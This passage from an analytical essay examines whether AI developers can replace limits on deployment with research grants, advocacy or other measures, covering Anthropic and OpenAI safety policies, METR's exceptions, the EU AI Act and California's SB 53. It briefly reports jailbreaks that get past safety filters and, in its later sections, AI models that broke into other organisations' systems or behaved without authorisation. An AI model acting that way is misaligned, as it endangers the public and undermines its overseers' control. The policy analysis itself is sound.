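# Substitutes for limiting deployment in AI safety commitments, such as funding external research

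## What a safety obligation requires and what might replace it

In AI safety commitments, the companies building the most capable AI models promise to test each model for severe dangers and to hold it back if they cannot contain the dangers they find. A company that holds a model back gives up revenue and may lose its lead over rivals, so it has reason to ask whether it could keep the same promise another way, such as by paying for safety research at universities.

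Suppose a company finishes a new model in March. The company's tests suggest that the model could coach a person with no laboratory training through much of the work of making a biological weapon. The company has built a filter to catch such requests, but its testers still get past it about once in fifty attempts, and the engineers want three more months. The company has publicly promised not to release a model like this without working protections. It proposes to release the model in April anyway and give $50 million to university researchers who study how to make filters harder to evade.

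The grant could do a lot of good. By 2028 it might lead to a filter that protects every model on the market. But anyone who wants to misuse the April model can start in April, so it is unclear whether the company has kept its promise.

### The promise

The company in this example is a frontier developer, meaning one whose general-purpose models match or exceed the most capable in existence. Many such companies have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and handles severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

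These promises are usually if-then commitments. If a model shows a given dangerous capability, the developer must have stated protections in place or hold the model back. A level of ability that triggers such duties is called a capability threshold. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, works through one example in detail. Its threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The primer's notes give rough figures: the person has a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 percent.

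The "then" consists of two safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a particular model. First, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. Second, it must store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. This is necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model until it can.

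The April release breaches this commitment. A filter that fails once in fifty attempts does not reliably stop a determined user, and the commitment does not give the developer a third option of paying for research.

Other commitments specify a result and leave developers more choice in how to achieve it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to deploy a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges in its appendix that the danger depends on society's countermeasures as well as on the model. For example, tight enough controls on DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. A developer could therefore argue that funding DNA screening is a valid substitute because it reduces the same risk as a better filter. However,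 the Seoul text's examples of mitigation are changes to a system's behaviour and security for its weights, so this argument requires a loose reading of the text. The screening would also have to work by the day of release, and a new research grant would not have produced results by then.

The size of grant that seems sufficient also depends on whether the developer measures absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk its model poses after safeguards, regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival has been selling an equally knowledgeable model with an equally leaky filter since January, the April model's absolute risk is unchanged, but its marginal risk is smaller because an attacker could already use the rival's model. A developer that counts only marginal risk has less to make up for, so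 a smaller grant will look like enough.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that marginal increases in risk can each look acceptable and still compound into a large total increase. Their warning is about models whose weights anyone can download, but the same arithmetic applies to other models. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of an attack by a tenth, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high as it began.

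### Degrees of limiting deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment is release to customers or the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. Outsiders have little chance of noticing this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment, unlike external deployment, doesn't produce signals that a regulator can observe.

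A developer can limit deployment to different degrees, depending on how many people can access the model and for how long. Suppose the April model would have 10 million users from its first day.

A three-month delay keeps all 10 million users away for about 90 days, or 900 million user-days, and then lets everyone in at once. The protection outlasts the delay only if engineers use the time to finish the filter or outsiders use it to prepare. Halting a rollout has the same effect for as long as the halt lasts. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

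Release to selected users reduces the number of people with access. If the company admits only 2,000 vetted researchers during those 90 days, exposure falls to 180,000 user-days, which is 0.02 percent of what a general release would have produced. The risk may not fall by as much, because a single determined attacker is enough to cause harm, so the reduction depends on whether the vetting keeps such an attacker out. Bengio and colleagues list both staged release to limited groups and identity checks on customers among the usual ways of reducing risk.

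The company could also disable a function, such as all help with laboratory methods, for biology students as well as terrorists. All 10 million people could then use the rest of the model from the first day, and the dangerous part would be unavailable as long as the block worked. Such blocks do fail, because users "jailbreak" models by finding phrasings that make them ignore their restrictions.

Withdrawal limits only future use. If the company withdraws the model 30 days after launch, users have already had 300 million user-days of access, and an attacker keeps whatever he learned in that month. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, one whose weights it has published for download, because it does not control the downloaded copies.

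The number of users is a poor measure of internal deployment. Only the company's staff can access the model, but as Stix and colleagues note, it may run with different safeguards and permissions from the customer version, and the company may use it to help build its successor. A limit on internal deployment therefore has to restrict what the model does. For example, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

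That waiting period was one of several measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026, and press accounts of them differ. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week delay in training the next one. The Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes the training delay but no pause in releases. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces one paragraph of Amodei's essay, and that paragraph is also about training. The training delay is therefore better attested than the release pause. It sets the company back, but it is not a limit on deployment because it does not keep any existing model from anyone.

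### What a developer might offer instead

The $50 million grant is one of several things that a developer could put forward.

| Candidate substitute | How it could lower risk |
|---|---|
| External research | Researchers outside the company invent better safeguards, and developers adopt them. |
| External evaluation | Outside testers find a weakness before an attacker does, and the developer fixes it. |
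| Stronger defences in society | An attack fails, or does less damage, even though a model helped the attacker. |
| Public advocacy and disclosure | New laws or shared information lead other developers to take more care. |
| In-house safety goals | The company's own staff build stronger safeguards by a stated date. |

Labs can support external research in ways other than giving money. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list from July 2024, includes early access to models, permission to retrain them, mentoring and free credits for using them. The amounts could be small. Anthropic, for example, had given some researchers about $1,000 in credits each.

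Bengio and colleagues mention several societal defences against biological attacks, including screening of DNA orders, networks that detect outbreaks early, and vaccine stockpiles. They report little concrete evidence on how well most societal defences work against AI-related harm, and they present these defences as an addition to safeguards on the model.

In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI asks the United States Congress to build national safety rules on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Neither document prevents the release of a model, and the statement does not bind the signatories' employers.

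These actions protect against different models. Evaluation and in-house work can make the April model safer if they finish before April. Research grants mostly benefit later models. Laws and social defences take even longer, but they also protect against rivals' models, which a delay by a single company cannot do. This is the best argument for substitutes. If three other companies are about to sell the same capability, one company's three-month delay may protect very few people, while better screening of DNA orders would protect against all four companies' models.

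Some proposals build the substitution into the commitment, so that crossing a threshold leads to a shift of resources. The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, has suggested that if work on AI systems that automate AI research passes a risk threshold, policy should reward companies for moving resources out of it, either into spreading existing AI more widely or into safety research and social resilience. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a related rule that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to serving customers and another share to safety research.

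Computing power that such schemes direct to safety research can't be used to build more capable models, so the dangerous activity shrinks as the safe one grows. The $50 million grant, by contrast, leaves the April release unchanged. The schemes also restrain research and development far more than external deployment, which they may well increase. A company that had to spend all its computing power on customers would stop advancing its models and sell as much access as it could.

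### Substitute, complement, payment to victims

Any of these actions is a substitute if the developer offers it in place of limiting deployment and counts it towards the same obligation. A safety action taken in addition to limiting deployment is a complement, and it leaves the obligation unchanged. Payment to victims comes after harm and settles what the developer owes the people it hurt.

The $50 million can be any of these, even though the university receives the same amount and does the same work in each case. If the company releases in April and points to the grant as its reason for not waiting for the filter, the grant is a substitute. Without it, the company would have no answer to the charge that it broke its promise. If the company waits until July, finishes the filter and also makes the grant, the grant is a complement, and the July release would have been just as proper without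 it. The company might instead release in April and offer nothing. If an attacker then uses the model, and the survivors agree to a settlement in which the company pays $50 million to the same university group because the survivors want the research done, the grant is a payment to victims.

A company can also change its claim later. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a fund for the public good, which might donate to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly and address the effects of AI on jobs. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, does not link the fund to a decision about releasing a model, so on that account the fund is not a substitute for limiting deployment. It would become one if the company later cited it as a reason for releasing a model that its safety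 framework required it to hold back.

The prospect of having to pay victims may make developers more careful, and Bengio and colleagues count liability rules and insurance among the incentives open to governments. But the damage from the worst outcomes would exceed what a developer could pay. The Carnegie Endowment primer's reference point for catastrophic damage is the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. Scripps News put Anthropic's stock market value at around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026. If a company of that size caused a second such pandemic, paying out its entire value would still leave nine-tenths of the economic loss uncovered, not counting any compensation for the deaths.

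## What company safety policies accept in place of holding back

Companies began to publish if-then commitments in September 2023, and the people who drafted the first ones already expected that a developer might someday want to proceed without the promised protections. They worried that if cautious companies stopped while incautious ones carried on, dangerous models would arrive anyway and the cautious companies would lose influence over what happened next. They therefore wrote exceptions that let a developer continue if it does certain other things. These conditions are the closest that company policies come to a list of accepted substitutes, and they consist mostly of public candour and political advocacy. None of the policies discussed here specifies an amount of research funding that would permit a release.

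### The exceptions of 2023

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes if-then commitments that cover scaling as well as deployment. Scaling here means making AI systems more capable in any way, such as through larger training runs or better tools.

Under the exception, a developer may continue scaling in some cases where it believes that other companies' scaling poses unacceptably high risks and it has exhausted its other means of preventing them, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". It must then keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind all developers, itself included. It must also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is invoking the exception and that its scaling is no longer safe. METR does not name the board or anyone else as having to approve the decision.

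A company qualifies here only if it has already tried advocacy and failed. The company with the April model could not qualify by starting a lobbying campaign in the week of the release. It would also have to admit to the authorities that its own systems pose an immediate risk of catastrophe, and few companies would want to sell a model after that. The $50 million grant would not help it qualify, because research on filters does not stop other companies from scaling.

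Anthropic (2023) had put its own first policy into effect a week earlier, on 19 September, with advice from METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each higher level. ASL-3, the first level above the models of that time, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

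The exception in that policy was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would itself help with the defence. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with government authorities, and it would publish its reasons as far as possible. The board had to approve ordinary changes to the policy after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's conduct.

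A footnote in the same document matters more for substitutes than the emergency clause does. Anthropic wrote there that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attacks improved. Better DNA screening, whoever paid for it, could therefore have relaxed the obligation, but only once it had lowered the danger. The footnote also set an absolute standard for risk. Anthropic would not count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, because the danger of a rival's model did not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

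### Lowering the bar when a rival has none

By May 2025 Anthropic had changed its position on rivals. Under a footnote in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason is that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did lower them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation that reduced the risk to acceptable levels. The footnote is attached to the clause on policy changes, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, would propose the change, and the board would approve it in consultation with the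 trust.

METR's version requires a developer to exhaust advocacy before it continues. Anthropic's version allows advocacy to start afterwards and does not require the company to succeed at it or spend any particular amount. Advocacy is therefore a full substitute, because the company can lower its safeguards and advocate instead. But if Congress passed a law two years after the company lowered its safeguards, the law would not address the risk during those two years.

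The same policy let Anthropic make a second kind of replacement, on much stricter terms. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance. The policy's examples include blocking some of the model's responses, handing certain subjects to a less capable model, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, or delete the weights if the problem was their security.

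The April company could use a provision like this by switching off all help with laboratory methods until its engineers finished the filter. If the block held, the public would be about as safe as with the finished filter. The university grant would not provide that level of safety.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, also covers the case where a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its leadership makes the decision with advice from an internal safety group, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which is a weak requirement if the rival has hardly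 any, and share information to support its claim that they are. The framework does not require advocacy in return.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. The details below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Its introduction describes the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It gives the same reason METR gave in 2023, that if careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace of AI development.

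For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its first ones. However, the consequence of falling short has changed. The earlier policy required Anthropic to withdraw the model if interim measures failed. Now, if its practice no longer matches a published description of its safeguards, Anthropic promises to track and report the deviation, and to make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

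#### Goals in place of conditions

Anthropic now lists much of the work that pauses were supposed to force in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals for security, alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), safeguards and policy. One goal is "moonshot" research into defending the company against the world's best-resourced attackers. Another is an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all the outsiders in Anthropic's paid bug-hunting programme. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and will grade its own progress against them. If it misses one, it has to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report, but the policy does not then prevent it from releasing a model.

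Some of the goals have led to work. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had launched the moonshot projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. Launching a project is easier than achieving unprecedented security, so this early success is weak evidence of how the company will treat goals that turn out to be hard.

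#### Proceeding on marginal risk

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and some internal ones. The report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, then inform the board and the trust.

Further duties arise if Anthropic finds that AI systems such as its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own share is small. Anthropic must then cover four more topics:

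- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison entered into its assessment of risk
- what good comes of keeping its models in service or advancing the frontier, including its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

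The approval requirement is stricter than the 2025 footnote, which required the company only to consult the trust. The advocacy requirement is looser. In 2025 Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making its case to the government, but now it only has to describe whatever steps it took. A company that had held two meetings with senators could comply by reporting them. The policy also requires the company to cover the four topics when an argument contributes "partly" to the decision, but requires a vote only when the argument plays a major role, and it gives no test for distinguishing the two.

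Anthropic does not have to fund research in order to proceed with a release, but it may cite its ability to do safety research as one of the benefits of proceeding. This is a fair consideration, since a company with advanced models can study problems that others can't. But research would be a substitute for holding back only if the release obliged the company to do or fund it.

#### When Anthropic still promises to delay

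An appendix keeps some promises to hold back, depending on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
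| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument | To delay until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

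Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if two rivals are level with it and one of them has poor safeguards, because Anthropic doesn't lead and not all of its competitors are careful. The 2023 drafters worried about this situation, and it may well be the usual one. Uncertainty also makes delay less likely, because both promises depend on strong or clear evidence about other companies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

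The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which would exclude the April model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's own contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not consider the second threshold crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace steady. That reading is defensible for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means that a company could hand much of its research over to AI before either promise to delay took effect.

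Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it remains free to pause when nothing obliges it to. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the appendix does not cover.

### The dispute over the new policy

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main task and led the work on version 3. Karnofsky (2026) defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long post that he presents as his own view. He argues that a safety policy should aim for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". His reasons concern safety rather than the value of business. He thinks that requirements that burden companies heavily for modest benefits hamper the employees who care most about safety, tempt everyone else to meet the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose,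 and eventually turn people against safety rules in general.

Karnofsky's main example is the safeguards that the old policy implied for the next levels of capability. People at Anthropic understood these safeguards to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing the company about as much in some other way.

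A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down alone, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. The staff who judged the evidence knew this, and Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements, but they were becoming less clear-cut. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The pressure Karnofsky describes can easily bias such assessments.

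This is a good argument for changing something, but it doesn't show which change to make. Anthropic could have kept the consequences and given the judgement to people who wouldn't suffer them. Version 3 moves slightly in that direction by requiring outside review of some Risk Reports. Removing the consequences also removes the pressure and most of the threshold's purpose.

Karnofsky also argues that if one company paused alone, some companies close behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity. The pause might not raise the alarm either, because the company could be in what he calls a grey zone, unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced controlled trial, it still had no compelling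 evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He applies the same reasoning to METR's exception, which he now thinks was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger. If a company invoked the exception in the conditions of early 2026, he expects nobody would become concerned or do anything.

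He can imagine circumstances that would call for pausing alone, but he doubts that anyone could write them down in advance.

The first long comment under the post recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told the commenter that the policy bound the company and that people should hold it to its thresholds. The commenter accepts that the text always allowed revision, but says that people who predicted Anthropic would use that freedom were dismissed and insulted. The commenter therefore regards the switch to goals as "a meaningful breaking of a promise". Karnofsky partly agrees. He writes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause even if other companies did not, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

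Karnofsky and the commenter agree almost completely on whether the old requirements were achievable. The commenter had said for years that Anthropic could not secure its weights against states, and had expected the company to change the requirement before having to meet it. Karnofsky thinks this shows that the requirement was badly designed. The commenter concludes that Anthropic is poor at judging which safety problems it can solve, which would be a reason to doubt the new goals as well.

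Karnofsky and the commenter also disagree about what the old policy achieved. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, since that work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone knew that leadership had publicly declared the goal, and that the threat of a pause added little. If so, a Roadmap goal could work nearly as well. The commenter believes that someone can still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort, a trivial delay for a person building a weapon, but admits having thought about the question for only about five hours. Neither of them offers measurements.

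Karnofsky also raises, and largely concedes, the objection that goals a company can revise bind nobody. Nothing in the new text forces a Risk Report or a Roadmap to be good, and he relies on embarrassment, annoyed managers, performance reviews and comparison with other companies to make them good. These pressures may be enough inside a company whose staff care about the goals, but they give outsiders much less assurance, especially when a goal becomes expensive to meet and outsiders need that assurance most.

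The old policy had the same weakness, though. Anthropic rewrote the obligation before it became burdensome, instead of invoking its 2025 footnote, lowering its safeguards and starting a campaign in Washington. Its new policy describes the situation that the footnote was written for as likely but not yet real. A developer that can amend its promise and then keep the amended version doesn't need a substitute.

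### Two companies that held back

Karnofsky also wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like this would lead any frontier company to slow its development significantly and unilaterally. Two companies held something back that autumn.

In September, OpenAI limited deployment by halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company described a need to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, limited training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presented the essay announcing the delay as the second part of a September essay that called for AI development to slow down.

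In the paragraph of his essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. It therefore moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the decision. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, reads the full essay as also announcing that a significant number of researchers will move from making models more capable to making them safe. On that reading, the safety work complements the delay, which gives the researchers time to do it.

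The delay is evidence that a leading company can give up some time without its rivals doing the same. By Amodei's estimate, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic had been on the stock market for eleven days, and WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show that the delay cost Anthropic little, since the same essay contained much else and other news also moves prices. But the rise is some evidence against the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a voluntary delay.

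The delay is weaker evidence about whether policies can make companies hold back. Amodei's paragraph presents it as a fresh decision and cites no clause that required it, so Karnofsky's prediction, which was about slowing down because of a policy, still stands. His wider argument even gains some support, because he had said that whether it is wise for one company to pause alone depends on the political climate, and that climate changed. Between July and September, as KTVU recounts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and calls for caution won wider support. A company with a flexible policy could respond to that change, but it was equally free not to.

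Neither case closely resembles the April release. Anthropic kept selling its existing models while it waited, so it delayed future revenue but lost no current revenue. OpenAI did withhold a new model, but because of the model's own unauthorised behaviour, which can put customers off as well as endanger the public. A filter that fails to stop would-be poisoners barely affects ordinary customers, so the company with the April model would have less commercial reason to wait.

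It is also unknown how long one company could keep up such a delay. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety progress by January is unsatisfactory, and each further week would hurt the company more than the last if rivals were catching up. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation to slow it by barring any company from training or deploying models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

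## What the law accepts

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover frontier developers, but only the European rules come close to barring deployment in the way Amodei proposes. Most duties in these laws are duties of conduct, which require a developer to do something, such as assess a risk, take steps to reduce it, report an accident or let an auditor in. A duty of result requires the developer to achieve a particular outcome, such as ensuring that none of its models is on the market while that model's risk is too high.

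A developer can meet part of a duty of conduct by paying others, because much of the required work is for sale. If the law requires outsiders to test a model, the developer can hire a testing firm. Once the firm has done competent work, the developer has met that duty, even if the results are alarming. It still has to report the results truthfully and decide what to do about them. A duty of result depends on how dangerous the model is when people can use it, so spending on safety counts toward that duty only once it reduces the danger.

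### The European rule on unacceptable risk

*Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This risk comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and affects the EU market through the model's wide reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developers' duties include risk assessment, mitigation and incident reporting, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

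Article 55 does not specify how far a developer must reduce the risk, or by what means. DNA screening that already works could therefore count as mitigation, but a research grant that has yet to produce anything could not.

The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Under Commitments 4 and 5, reproduced on the same website, a signatory sets criteria for acceptable risk, uses them to decide whether to proceed, and takes enough safety measures to make the model's risks acceptable. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch policy organisation, points out that the signatory must make this judgement before deployment.

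Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a signatory to proceed only once the risk is acceptable. Until then, the signatory must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it, as far as necessary. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risk. The measure imposes a duty of result and does not list paying for something else, such as external research, as an option.

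Suppose the April company has signed the code, and its criterion allows no more than one in ten thousand dangerous requests to get past the filter. A filter that fails once in fifty attempts lets through 200 times as many as that. The company could wait until July, or release the model in April with all laboratory help switched off, but it could not use the grant to justify releasing the full model in April. It could have chosen a laxer criterion, since signatories specify their own. But the criteria have to concern the risks from the model, so it would be hard to defend one that made a risk acceptable because the company had given money to a university.

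The code also contains duties that a developer meets largely by paying. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A signatory is exempt only if it shows its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Paying the evaluator doesn't relax Measure 4.2, so the signatory still has to hold the model back if the evaluator's findings show that the risk is unacceptable.

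Developers do not have to sign the code. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a developer that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The alternative replaces the code, but the developer must still meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission judges whether the alternative is adequate, so a developer cannot simply declare that a grant is enough.

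The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Article 93 of the Act allows it to request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

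Article 93 also allows the Commission to negotiate with the developer before making a request. The developer can offer commitments to mitigate the risk, and the Commission can then make them binding and close the case. A developer might offer to fund societal defences, much as some polluters settle environmental cases by paying for local projects. But the commitments have to address the systemic risk, so a promise to fund general research would meet that requirement poorly, and the Commission is free to refuse any offer.

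### California's duty to follow one's own framework

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Measure 4.2. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

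AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, outside assessors, and the review of mitigations before deployment. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, and send that office regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment.

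These are all duties of conduct, and none sets a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. The statute also doesn't let a developer pay instead of meeting a duty. It allows private donations to a public computing cluster that the University of California might host, but donating would earn a developer no credit towards its safety duties.

The duty to comply with one's own framework is unusual because the developer decides what the framework requires. If the April company's framework promises without exception to withhold a model until its filter works, the April release breaks both the promise and the law. But if the framework instead makes an exception once the company has given $50 million to independent research on filters, the company can make the grant, release the model without a working filter, and still comply.

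California's attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under these provisions, might argue that the extra sentence makes the framework defective. The statute defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is the risk that the developer's own model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The grant does nothing about that risk in April. But the argument would probably fail, because the developer only has to describe how it approaches mitigation, and the statute sets no minimum standard for how well the approach must work.

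A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would prevent the company from telling the public that the grant had made the April model safe. Its report on the model would also have to summarise the finding that the model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon, and list the steps the company took under its framework, presumably including the grant. These disclosures would be embarrassing, but a company willing to make them would still comply with the law.

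The attorney general could also cite the legislature's findings, which state that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Findings can help a court interpret unclear provisions, but this finding imposes no duty of its own. A substitution clause in a framework would therefore probably determine what counts as compliance under the text of SB 53.

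The company might be able to add the sentence at the last moment. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the statute doesn't require advance notice. The company could amend its framework on 1 April, release the model the same day and publish the amendment on 30 April. Leaving the old promise on its website in the meantime would be risky, though, because a court might consider it a misleading statement about the company's compliance.

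Without the extra sentence, the company would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. If a court found a single violation, the company would spend $49 million less by breaking its framework and paying the penalty than by making the grant. Paying the penalty would not make the release lawful, and the company could still be liable under other laws. But these provisions give no one the power to order the model off the market.

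SB 53 also makes firm promises riskier for a developer than loose ones. A developer that promises to pause can be fined if it doesn't, while one that publishes goals and expressly declines to commit to them is much harder to fine for missing them. If a framework published under SB 53 contained a clause like Anthropic's 2025 footnote or OpenAI's clause about reckless rivals, the developer could lower its safeguards on the stated terms and still comply.

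### New York and Illinois

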